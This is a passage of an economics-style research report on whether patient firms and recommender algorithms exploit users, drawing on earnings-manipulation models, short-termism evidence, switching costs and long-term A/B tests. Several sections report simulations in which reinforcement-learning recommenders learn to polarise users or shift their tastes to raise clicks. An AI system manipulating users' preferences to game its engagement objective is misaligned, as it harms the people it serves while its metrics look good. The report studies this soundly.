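Even if a firm treats its users well because it is perfectly patient about its profits, one still has to show that what is good for today's users makes a lasting difference before drawing a conclusion about the far future. Greaves and MacAskill are wary of a similar inference about charity. They think handing out bednets against malaria, their example of an excellent way to help people now, is unlikely to also be the best way to help the far future, and they borrow the phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence" for such a coincidence.

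A research note from Forethought argues that decisions made in the coming decades could shape the long-term future, and that people would make those decisions better if they were better informed and more in touch with their own values. It proposes aligned feeds as one of five tools for this purpose. The reasoning is plausible, but the note describes itself as rough and concedes that people can make decisions they fully endorse and that are bad for the world. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, so even those who accept the view need further support for treating recommenders as a longtermist priority.

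The same questions now arise about AI assistants. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* notes that people increasingly ask them for advice and may come to depend on them for important decisions. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) ask whether it is worth trying to influence how AI systems behave, since competition might undo any choice a company makes today. They accept that competition narrows the choices open to companies and may push them towards sycophancy, where a chatbot flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of the truth.

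But they expect companies to keep considerable freedom, because there will be only a few leading ones and users don't care strongly about every detail. For instance, an assistant that encourages people to reflect on their values may mildly annoy some of them, but not enough to make them switch to another. Early choices could also last. People used to assistants with ethical commitments may be horrified by one without them, while people used to an assistant that acts purely as an instrument may expect the next one to help with anything legal.

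This gives outsiders something to change besides the date, without relying on firms to be patient. Vendrov and Nixon expect the profit motive to eventually produce the good outcome, whereas MacAskill and Davidson's argument requires it to leave several outcomes open. But users who would tolerate a mildly annoying prompt to reflect would probably also tolerate a mildly harmful habit, and a company that knew this could use the same freedom to keep the habit for as long as it was profitable.

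## The view that firms stay short-sighted

Many people make a firm's decisions, each with their own pay, career and deadlines, and a choice that damages the company can be sensible for everyone involved. In the argument for restraint, a firm is instead a single decision-maker that weighs a gain now against losses later. A company full of capable people may still reduce its long-term value, because the people who foresee the damage gain little by preventing it.

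### Targets and careers

Suppose an engineer can spend the next quarter either raising clicks or making the product more trustworthy. Her manager can count the clicks when the quarter ends but can hardly tell whether users trust the product more. Economists call this a multitasking problem, after Holmström and Milgrom (1991). If an employer rewards the task it can measure, employees put less effort into the one it can't. Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the idea to whole companies, which have to choose between pursuing growth and profit margins while investors change their minds about which matters more.

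At a platform funded by advertising, clicks can be measured and also bring in money, so an employee who raises them looks good to her manager, and her manager looks good to the finance department.

Managers also leave their firms. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) reports that chief executives and finance chiefs in its sample of listed American firms left at an average rate of 12.3% a year, which means only about half remain after five years. If the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year, a manager who counts only the profits from years she expects to be there discounts them at about 25%. In the earlier example of a seller that could gain 60 by cheating, the lost profits are worth 100 to the firm but only about 39 to such a manager, so she cheats although the firm's owners would not.

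Paying managers in shares is supposed to curb short-sightedness by giving them a stake in what happens after they leave, but managers can sell their shares. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) reviews several studies of this. In one, chief executives close to retirement cut research spending, which raised current earnings. In another, firms spent less on research, advertising and equipment when their managers' share awards were about to vest, which would free the managers to sell.

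### Why managers inflate earnings when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price can still have reason to raise this year's earnings by reducing later earnings, even if investors see through everything. This contradicts economists' usual argument that such managers won't do this because investors will notice and the share price will fall.

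In his model a firm has "natural" earnings, meaning what it would earn if nobody manipulated earnings. Part of any change in them is lasting and part is luck. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so investors forecast future earnings from present and past ones. When this year's earnings come in a dollar higher than expected, investors raise their forecast for every later year by a fraction of a dollar, w. This fraction is larger when more of the surprises last.

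The manager can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for example by spending less on looking after clients or charging existing customers so much that fewer remain. Investors see the firm's earnings but not the borrowing. She gives up the least valuable projects first, so each borrowed dollar costs more than the one before. With a discount rate r of 10%, the first dollar costs $1.10 next year, so the firm breaks even on it and loses money on every further dollar.

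The manager owns shares and will sell a fraction s of them at today's price and keep the rest. Stein gives several reasons she might care about today's price: a takeover could force her to sell, the firm might need to issue new shares, or her pay might depend on the price.

Let w be 0.5 and s be 6%. If she borrows one more dollar, the firm pays it out as a dividend, and investors add 50 cents to their forecast for every future year. At 10%, that stream is worth $5, so the firm's market value rises by $5 and she collects her gain on the 6% she sells. Next year's cost falls only on the 94% she keeps. She therefore continues to borrow until the last dollar costs x next year, where

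0.94 · x / 1.10 = 1 + 0.06 · 5

which gives x = $1.52. In general,

x = (1 + r) / (1 − s) · (1 + s · w / r)

| Weight on this year's earnings (w) | She sells no shares | She sells 6% | She sells 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.10 | $1.24 | $1.40 |
| 0.5 | $1.10 | $1.52 | $2.00 |
| 0.9 | $1.10 | $1.80 | $2.60 |

Suppose she borrows $10 million a year on these terms, which costs the firm $13 million the year after. Natural earnings are $100 million, so in a normal year she reports $97 million, which is the natural 100 plus the 10 borrowed minus 13 for last year's borrowing. Investors know her incentives, so they add back the 13, subtract the 10 and arrive at 100. The share price is right and nobody is deceived, but the firm earns $3 million a year less than it could.

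If she stops borrowing, she reports $87 million. Investors can't see that she stopped, so they make their usual corrections and conclude that natural earnings have dropped to $90 million. They cut their forecast by $5 million for every future year, and the firm's market value falls by $50 million. By giving up $10 million now, the firm avoids a cost of $13 million next year, worth about $11.8 million today, so its true value rises by about $1.8 million. But she loses more on the shares she sells than she gains from her part of that increase.

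If investors trusted her and made no corrections, she could raise the price by borrowing in secret, so the trust would not last. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The model is a counterexample to the claim that being smart makes a decision-maker patient. The manager knows exactly what the borrowing costs. Being cleverer wouldn't change her decision, because she is already making the best choice for herself, and an AI system in her position would choose the same way if it were scored on the share price. Nor would her decision change if investors were better at interpreting reported earnings. She would stop only if investors could see the borrowing itself or if she cared less about today's price.

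The result depends heavily on investors not being able to see the borrowing. Stein accepts that they can easily see whether a company has built a factory. Goodwill among users is much harder to see. When a platform adds more ads, its revenue rises, and an outsider can't readily tell how much of the increase came from using up people's patience.

Stein describes a case that suggests reported losses can affect how much a firm invests. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary, and at first their losses did not appear in its income statement. After accounting standards changed in 1985, they did. The subsidiary's yearly investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, although the company's own research budget kept growing. Other things may have changed in those years, as Stein's call for a broader study implies.

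### When a rival takes the quick gain

Competition can make it dangerous for a firm to give up quick gains, even if its managers and investors both want to. A rival that exploits its users has more money this year, which it can use to advertise, hire away engineers or buy the patient firm while its shares are cheap.

How serious this is depends on how long the rival stays ahead. If the exploitative policy from the start of the report lost 0.5% of its earnings a month instead of 2%, it would out-earn the patient policy for 20 months and build a total lead of about one month's profit. A firm with a few months' profit in the bank could wait that long. To an owner who discounts at 10% a year, the patient policy would still be worth almost 50% more than the exploitative one.

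A start-up that must raise money every year can't give up quick gains, particularly if users gather wherever most other users already are and a small lead becomes permanent. Likewise, in Stein's model, a firm without cash reserves must sell new shares and therefore care about today's share price. The threat from rivals is thus most plausible as a cause of short-sightedness in young companies in new markets, and least plausible in the large, profitable platforms.

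### Evidence from listed firms

The most quoted evidence is a survey of finance executives at 401 firms, supplemented by interviews with others, in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked what a company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Of the listed firms, 79.9% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 7.9% would change their accounting assumptions. On a separate question, 78% said they would give up some economic value for steady earnings.

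The executives' reasons sound like Stein's model. They believed that the market expects any well-run firm to find the last cent or two needed to meet its target, so a firm that fails must have something seriously wrong with it. One compared a missed target to a cockroach, which makes people imagine "hundreds behind the walls". Careers mattered more than bonuses, with 77.4% agreeing that meeting targets helps management's reputation and 40.1% agreeing that it helps bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive said. Rajgopal, quoted in Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, said that finance chiefs dislike the system but have to play along.

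Only about a tenth of the executives approached replied, and they described what they would do in a hypothetical case. The survey also gives some reason to doubt that the stock market is to blame for short-sightedness. Among its 46 private firms, 86.4% would cut the same kinds of spending and 59.1% would delay the project. These shares are slightly higher than for listed firms, but the differences mean little with so few private firms.

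Asker and colleagues compared investment records from 2001 to 2011, pairing each listed American firm with the private firm closest to it in size in the same industry. On average, the private firms added buildings and equipment worth 6.8% of their total assets each year, compared with 3.7% for the listed firms. The private firms also responded more to opportunities. When sales growth was ten percentage points higher, they invested an extra 1.2% of assets, compared with 0.3% for the listed firms.

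Listed firms might respond less to investment opportunities than private firms because private firms invest too much, or because managers of listed firms avoid effort and difficult decisions. To separate these explanations from market pressure, Asker and colleagues compared industries by how strongly share prices react to earnings news. Listed and private firms responded equally to opportunities in industries where prices do not react, and the gap was wider where prices react more strongly. Stein's model predicts this pattern, which the other explanations don't obviously predict.

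The finding does not extend to the companies this report mostly covers. The largest tenth of listed firms responded to opportunities more strongly than the private firms did. The data also leave out research spending, which is a large part of technology companies' investment.

Terry does cover research, in about 1,500 mostly larger firms between 1990 and 2018. He compared firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts with firms that just missed. Far more firms landed just above the forecast than just below it, and those just above had research growth 4.4 percentage points lower and markedly lower growth in patents over the next four years. The two groups should look alike if luck alone separated them. Spending on equipment showed no clear difference, but accountants spread it over many years, so it hardly affects the current year's profit. Managers who just met the forecast earned 3.6% more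 and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year.

Terry says these comparisons do not measure the effect of meeting a target, because firms partly choose whether they meet it. The comparisons show that some firms cut research to meet the target.

*Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism* (Errico, Lavia and Pollio, 2025) provides the closest parallel to exploiting users. It makes the same comparison for markups, the margin of price over cost. Markups grew 1.36 percentage points faster at firms that just met the forecast than at firms that just missed it. Two years later, the chief executives of the firms that just met it had also become gloomier about their customers in calls with investors, by almost 10% relative to those at firms that just missed. So managers appear to raise prices to reach a target and to know that they may lose customers as a result.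 The result about customers rests on only 1,770 observations of the wording of calls, and the comparison is no more causal than Terry's.

### Short-sighted managers and far-sighted owners

Terry argues that boards don't shield managers from this pressure, despite the waste it causes, because they want managers to face it. In his model, managers enjoy running a big research operation and would spend too much on it, but the threat of punishment for missing a target restrains them. Managers cut some good projects at the wrong moment, but on balance the pressure raises the value of the firm by about 1%.

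When firms do less research, the loss falls mainly on others, because research at one firm helps other firms. The whole economy grows more slowly, by an estimated 0.05 percentage points a year. In this model, an owner uses a manager who looks short-sighted to protect the firm's long-run value.

Errico and colleagues reach a similar result for prices. In their analysis, managers without targets charge too little because they want a large customer base. Targets correct this and raise annual profits by 1.2%. They estimate that consumers gain slightly overall, since households also receive the higher profits. But in an earlier draft, Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023) estimated that consumers lost 4% of their welfare. Because the estimate changed sign between drafts, it is a poor guide to whether customers gain or lose.

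Both models assume that managers would overspend if left alone. The size of the benefit to owners depends on that assumption, but the facts about firms near their forecasts don't.

### The damage that has not appeared

Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for at least 40 years. If they were right, the harm should have shown up by now, but corporate profitability has not declined.

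This is good evidence against the most alarming versions of the charge. It is weaker evidence against the effects Terry estimates. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year adds up to about 2% of output over 40 years, which would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes. In his model, the firms themselves also become more valuable. Firms could also keep profits steady by raising prices on existing customers.

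Another objection is that investors often pay high prices for companies that have never made a profit, which they would not do if they cared only about this year. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even a trader who sells within weeks can profit from a long-term investment, because the price rises as soon as the market learns of it. This explanation works for investments that the market can see.

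Stein had already answered the point about start-ups with the example of Genentech, a biotechnology company. When a firm's product does not yet exist, its current earnings are almost no guide to its future, so w is close to zero and the manager gains little by inflating them. An investor told Stein that analysts of such firms joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The pressure to inflate earnings arrives as the business matures.

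Firms may also focus on another short-term number in the meantime. If investors value a young social network by its active users, its managers have a reason to inflate that count, for instance by sending a flood of notifications. This would be somewhat healthier than inflating clicks, because active users are at least a measure of retention, but it would still sacrifice some of next year's results for this year's.

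Defenders of the market also note that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replied that prices would also rise if managers were too reluctant to invest, because they would announce only very profitable projects. The manager in the example above rejects any project that returns less than 52%.

### Founder control

Most chief executives of listed companies own very little of the company they run, and the median in Asker and colleagues' sample held 0.66% of the shares. But Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so nobody can take the company over or dismiss him against his will, and Meta earns enough that it seldom needs to sell new shares. His position is therefore close to the column of Stein's model in which the manager sells nothing and stops borrowing at $1.10, however closely investors watch the quarterly results.

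The nearest evidence gives this prediction mixed support. More than four-fifths of larger private American firms are managed by a controlling shareholder, which fits the higher investment that Asker and colleagues found among private firms. But in the survey by Graham and colleagues, listed firms whose insiders held a lot of stock were no less willing to sacrifice value to meet a target. Of these firms, 58.0% would delay the project, compared with 51.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The firms in both studies also may not resemble a giant platform run by its founder.

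Founder control also leaves many incentives inside the firm unchanged. A team leader at Meta still has a half-year target, may still change jobs before the damage shows, and may receive part of her pay in shares that she plans to sell. The founder can change the targets, but only if he knows the harm they do. A founder whom nobody can remove can also persist with bad long-term projects. This risk is behind the old argument for stock-market pressure, whose supporters say that managers who complain about it mostly want to spend the owners' money as they please.

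Meta is therefore an imperfect but useful test. If a company with a secure founder and plenty of cash still sacrifices its users' goodwill for quick revenue, fear of the stock market is a weak explanation. The remaining explanations are that the company has set bad targets, doesn't know how much the lost goodwill will hurt it, or has calculated that it will gain more than it loses.

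## The view that a far-sighted optimiser may still exploit its users

A firm with a secure founder, plenty of cash and excellent forecasts may still treat its users badly because doing so earns more over the firm's whole life. The repeat-sale condition allows for this when exploitation drives away few users, such as the 0.05% a month in the report's opening example.

A firm can also influence that percentage. Users may stay because leaving is expensive, because they have formed a habit, or because the service has changed what they want. These take time to build, so a far-sighted firm has more reason to invest in them than a short-sighted one.

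### Users who cannot easily leave

Someone who leaves a social network loses her contacts there and perhaps years of photographs and messages. Economists call such losses switching costs, and Paul Klemperer studied how firms respond to them in a series of papers beginning in the 1980s. In his simplest model, firms compete over two periods. They charge little in the first, sometimes less than their costs, to attract customers who are not yet attached to any firm. They then raise the price in the second for customers who now face switching costs.

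A more patient firm offers users a better deal at first but still raises the price later. Suppose that leaving a service would cost a user $60, that an equally good rival would treat her well, and that she discounts the future at 10% a year. She will then put up with extra advertising that costs her up to about $5.45 a year, because the present value of bearing that cost every year forever, starting now, is $60. If the firm earns as much from the ads as they cost her, and also discounts at 10%, it would spend up to $60 to sign her up. A firm that discounts at 50% would spend only up to about $16, because it puts less value on the same future income.

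A user who foresaw this and had several firms competing for her could collect the full $60 at the start and lose nothing overall. The users who are harmed are those who don't foresee it, or who joined when no rival was offering anything.

Patience can also help existing customers by keeping prices down. If new customers keep arriving and the firm has to charge everyone the same price, it must choose between earning more from existing customers and attracting new ones, and a patient firm puts more weight on attracting new ones. Klemperer (1995) argued that switching costs still tend to raise prices overall, although Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) found that they can lower them. A platform that personalises each user's feed can partly avoid choosing between existing and new customers, because it can show more ads to the users least likely to leave.

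The writer Cory Doctorow gave the best-known popular account of this process, which he calls "enshittification". He argues that a platform first treats its users well. Once they find it hard to leave, it makes the service worse for them to benefit business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. When the business customers also depend on the platform, it takes back the value it gave them. He mainly blames weak competition and regulation, rather than short-sighted managers.

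In Doctorow's account the platform finally dies, but a slow and profitable decline can still be the plan that maximises long-run value for its owners. A firm that discounts at 10% a year loses little by dying in 30 years, because profits that distant hardly count. Doctorow argues from cases such as Facebook and Amazon, so his account doesn't show how many platforms follow this path or how fast.

### Users with an impulsive side

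People also overuse services that they could leave at any time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a post or video appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how the impulsive side will behave. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective side's benefit as the user's welfare.

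Let n be the average number of items that the reflective side wants in a session, v the value of each of these items, and w the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the same time. Let m be the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. Once the reflective side has had enough, the session continues for another m/(1 − m) items on average. Each of these costs the user w and gives her nothing, so

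items per session = n + m/(1 − m)

welfare per session = n(v − w) − w · m/(1 − m)

With n = 5, v = 2 and w = 1, the results are:

| Moreishness (m) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

At a moreishness of 0.9, a session would last 14 items and leave the user worse off, so she doesn't open the app. If a platform raised moreishness step by step, her sessions would grow longer until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit.

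This user foresees everything and is free to leave, which are stronger assumptions than most defenders of the optimistic view would require. Her freedom to leave guarantees only that using the service is no worse for her than not using it. A firm that earned money per item and knew these numbers would choose a moreishness of 0.83 whether or not it was patient, because she makes the same calculation at every visit. Real users differ, so a firm that treated them all alike would probably choose a lower level to avoid losing those who would quit first.

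Higher engagement can also be good for users. If the platform finds better items, sessions grow longer and welfare rises. But the platform cannot tell from session length alone whether users are staying for better items or on impulse. Often, items that appeal more to users' impulses are also more enjoyable on reflection, and welfare then rises with session length up to a point and falls after it.

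Kleinberg and colleagues show that there are only two reasons why the content that produces the longest sessions may not be the best for users. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

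A platform could find out which situation it is in by asking people after a session whether it was worth their time. If their answers improve with session length at first and then get worse, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. The model assumes that the platform wants to please its users but misreads their behaviour. A survey would help such a platform a great deal, but a firm that profits from the unwanted items could use the same survey to find out how many of them users will tolerate.

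Kleinberg and colleagues leave out addiction in the full sense, where past use changes how much a person wants something later. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) report an experiment that looked for both habit and weak self-control in about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to cut down on social media for a few weeks, and these participants kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Others could limit their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to.

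Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, but the changes in behaviour measured in their experiment do not. The experiment is good evidence that a company could profit from habit, though it does not test whether any company plans to.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models a platform that can deliberately make its service less worthwhile to join but harder to put down. The platform accepts the lower quality because it earns money from attention. Being able to charge for the service can reduce this incentive, which supports the earlier argument for subscriptions.

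### Recommenders that change what users want

A recommender can get more clicks by learning what a user already likes, or by changing her preferences so that she likes something easier to supply. The change may make her more predictable or more dependent on the service, as when someone comes to treat a chatbot as a companion. Because the extra clicks come later, an algorithm rewarded only for the next click gains nothing by changing her, but one rewarded for total clicks over many sessions can gain by giving up some clicks now to do so.

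Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a news service that recommends 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Right-wing articles make her more partisan, which raises her chance of clicking left-wing ones to at most 75%.

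If she sees only left-wing articles, she clicks on an average of 12 out of 30. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to take her to the limit. Those eight would bring less than one click in total, but the 22 left-wing articles that followed would bring 16.5. An algorithm that maximised only the next click would never show her the first right-wing article.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a standard kind of reinforcement learning to train a recommender on five users with different politics, and it found a strategy of this sort. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed a left-wing user centrist and left-wing articles, and her clicks revealed her politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing articles, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It treated right-wing users the opposite way, and it used the same strategy on partisan users it had not been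 trained on. The centrist user's clicks did not respond to this treatment, and the recommender showed him what he liked.

The strategy may not have been necessary. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then stayed with the one that had received the most clicks. It got a similar number of clicks overall. But about a third of the first ten articles came from the opposing side, so it also polarised users by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show that leaving users as they were would have produced as many clicks.

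*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models users who adjust their tastes towards what they expect the service to offer. In this model, some tastes are easier to serve because users who have them choose less randomly. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole series of interactions. They scored what users consumed by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if shown items at random.

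| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows engagement, which was 31% higher with the long-horizon recommender than with the short-horizon one. But what people consumed with the long-horizon recommender had slightly negative value by their original standards. The short-horizon recommender moved people's tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so an algorithm can change people without planning to.

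Users whose tastes the recommender has changed have no reason to leave. By their current tastes the service suits them better than before, so neither retention nor a satisfaction survey would reveal a problem. The argument for restraint is weakest here because it depends on users noticing that something is wrong. Whether this is exploitation is also debatable, since people's tastes change whenever they discover something new. Carroll and colleagues accept that many changes are harmless. Their comparison with random items is a rough attempt to estimate how people would have changed without the recommender.

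The penalty kept people much closer to their original tastes, but engagement fell by about 30%, below what the short-horizon recommender achieved. A firm that cared only about engagement would have no reason to use the penalty.

Giving an algorithm a short horizon also does not guarantee that it will act short-sightedly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, set learners a game in which cooperating costs half a point now and earns a full point in the next round. Learners that care only about the present should refuse to cooperate, and under ordinary training they did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated earlier were collecting the benefit when the outer loop compared them. With large groups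 of learners, the outer loop often selected for cooperation, although no learner was looking ahead.

Krueger and colleagues repeated this with a toy news service, where every article increased the reader's interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top story became less likely to return. The outer loop selected recommenders that predicted clicks accurately. Accuracy improved faster than under ordinary training, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. A recommender can predict clicks better by losing the readers who are hard to predict, and the accuracy score does not include the business a firm would lose with them.

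In this experiment, the outer loop reduced the changes in users when the recommender's accuracy was below 60%, and increased them only when it was above that level. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the opportunity. If that holds more widely, a more capable optimiser would exploit users more in this way. The outer loop that YouTube runs with AI agents has a similar structure, but that is not evidence that YouTube's system changes its users.

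In all three simulations, the researchers decided in advance how recommendations would affect people. The results are good evidence that common training methods will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not that real feeds have effects of this size. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate would show up, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

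### Competition, regulation and users who learn

Competition protects people from lock-in before they join a service. Afterwards it helps only if a rival offers enough to make switching worthwhile, and a rival may have little to offer someone whose tastes have already adapted to the service she uses. When people have little attention to spare, platforms try to take it from each other. Ichihashi and Kim find that more competition can then make services more addictive and leave users worse off.

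Regulators can make it easier to leave a platform. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to let people take their data elsewhere, and the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones. These rules do little about habits, but in Ichihashi and Kim's model, limiting how much people use a platform can make it less addictive.

A regulator would have to detect the manipulation of tastes before restricting it. Carroll and colleagues propose that, before launching a new recommender, companies use records of past behaviour to predict how it would change people. In their simulation the predictions were sometimes far off, but they correctly ranked the recommender with the penalty above the one without it.

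Users may also learn to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who can decide whether to start an item but not how long it will hold them. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one holds her for 10. If she always starts whatever the service offers, an algorithm that maximises engagement will offer the tempting one. To change that, she has to refuse the tempting video more than half the time, and each time she gives up whatever enjoyment it would have given her.

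Refusing a tempting video is worthwhile only for a user who looks far enough ahead. Shirali shows that there is a critical horizon, and that the algorithm effectively trains users who look less far ahead than this to suit its own objective. Users have a harder task when others really do prefer the tempting video, because the algorithm has to tell the two groups apart. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "not this", shortens the horizon that users need. But the platform decides whether to provide the button, and a platform that maximises engagement may not want the signal.

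### A platform that is patient and serves its users

A patient platform can lose very little by treating its users well. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform that shows a user two items at a time. Popular items are moderately good for everyone, while niche items suit a few users extremely well and the rest badly. The platform doesn't know which users those few are. Each time, the user picks the item that is best for her or ignores both, and the platform counts any pick as engagement.

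If niche fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing only popular items. Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts with one item of each kind and switches to popular items once the user's choices suggest that she isn't a niche fan.

| Platform's discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
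| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Exploring reduces engagement from most users only at the start, but it benefits a niche fan for as long as she uses the service. As the discount factor approaches 1, the exploring policy comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and users.

The policy still loses some engagement in every row, so a pure engagement maximiser would not adopt it, however patient it was. A patient platform would need some other reason, though a very weak one would be enough. In a chart, Besbes and colleagues label engagement as short-term revenue and users' benefit as long-term revenue. If satisfied users bring in more money later, a patient firm would explore to increase its profit. But their model does not include that link, and no user in it ever leaves for good.

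The large gain for users also depends on how niche tastes are modelled. If 1% of users are niche fans, each values a niche item at 99 and a popular item at 1, so nearly all the benefit goes to this 1%. That benefit adds little to engagement, because a fan already picks something about 84% of the time and can't exceed 100%. In simulations with other distributions of tastes, engagement and benefit also conflicted when few enough users liked niche items.

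Besbes and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Kleinberg and colleagues mainly because the users in their model always choose what is best for them, so the platform can learn from clicks what each person values. If these users had an impulsive side, the same clicks would also reveal which niche each of them could not stop watching, and a platform that earned money for each minute watched would have a reason to supply it. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent and changing preferences to future work.

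Their users' tastes are also fixed, so looking further ahead gives the platform a reason to learn about people. In the simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll and colleagues, tastes can change, and a longer horizon gives the algorithm a reason to change them. Klemperer's firms need to do neither, because their customers stay to avoid what they would lose by leaving. A longer horizon probably benefits listeners if a music service is trying to find each one's favourite obscure genre. It probably doesn't benefit viewers who regret much of what they watch on a video feed but keep coming back.

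## What long experiments show about short-run and long-run effects

The argument for restraint assumes that exploiting users brings gains at first but larger losses later, and that a good enough forecaster can predict this. If almost every change that raises clicks this week also raises the number of daily users next year, a patient firm and an impatient one will build much the same product. Some companies have tested whether short-run and long-run effects differ by leaving randomly chosen users on a changed version of a product for months or years.

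### How often the sign changes

Most of the experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues summarise did not regard sign reversals as a common problem. They thought that published work makes reversals look more frequent than they are, because they are more interesting to write about than tests with no surprises. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find a single experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. That definition is demanding, though, because it excludes effects that start clearly positive and end slightly negative. Nor can anyone find a reversal that happens after the test has ended.

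The most systematic comparison is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, by Netflix researchers Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023). The paper covers 200 tests of recommendation algorithms, which together compared 1,098 changed versions with the existing service. The researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the result at 63 days. If Netflix had launched every version that showed a significant improvement, the predicted and real results would have led to the same decision about 95% of the time.

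This sounds better than it is, because most versions made no detectable difference and it is easy to agree not to launch them. Zhang and colleagues also report that 79% of the versions chosen at 14 days deserved a launch at 63 days, and that the early decision caught 65% of all those that deserved one. Together, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

| | Launch at 63 days | No launch at 63 days |
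|---|---|---|
| Launch at 14 days | 62 | 17 |
| No launch at 14 days | 34 | 887 |

A company that never launched anything would have matched the 63-day decision about 90% of the time. Still, none of the mistaken launches was a clear reversal, since those versions had neither a significant benefit nor a significant harm at 63 days.

Two months is also a short period for measuring long-term effects. The 63-day outcome is an average over the whole period, and the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of it. Some agreement between the 14-day and 63-day results is therefore built in. All 200 tests concerned personalisation, so they are weak evidence about ads, prices or notifications.

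Switching users from a ranked feed to a chronological one is a much larger change, and its effect on use also has the same sign in the short and the long run. Most social networks once showed posts in chronological order and now rank them mainly by predicted engagement. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed again. They spent 3% less time on the service after ten days, and their use was still falling when the test ended. Similar tests in 2020 reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention was also substantially lower in such tests on several platforms, and that the effects lasted for months or years.

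So ranking by engagement does not, on the whole, drive users away. But the ordinary feeds in these tests also had rules that favoured good content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of optimising for clicks. It also measures use rather than welfare.

Effects often change in size over time but not direction. Pinterest found that a badging feature raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began but by only 2.5% in the long run. At YouTube, more varied recommendations on the home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months.

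Participants in the workshop said that a change in how a social network ranks content takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up exponentially, only about 15% of it is visible after a week. On that curve, a change that has reduced daily users by 0.1% after a week will eventually reduce them by nearly 0.7%. A team that weighs the 0.1% loss against extra ad revenue can make the wrong choice, even though it has correctly measured the effect as negative.

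### Where reversals occur

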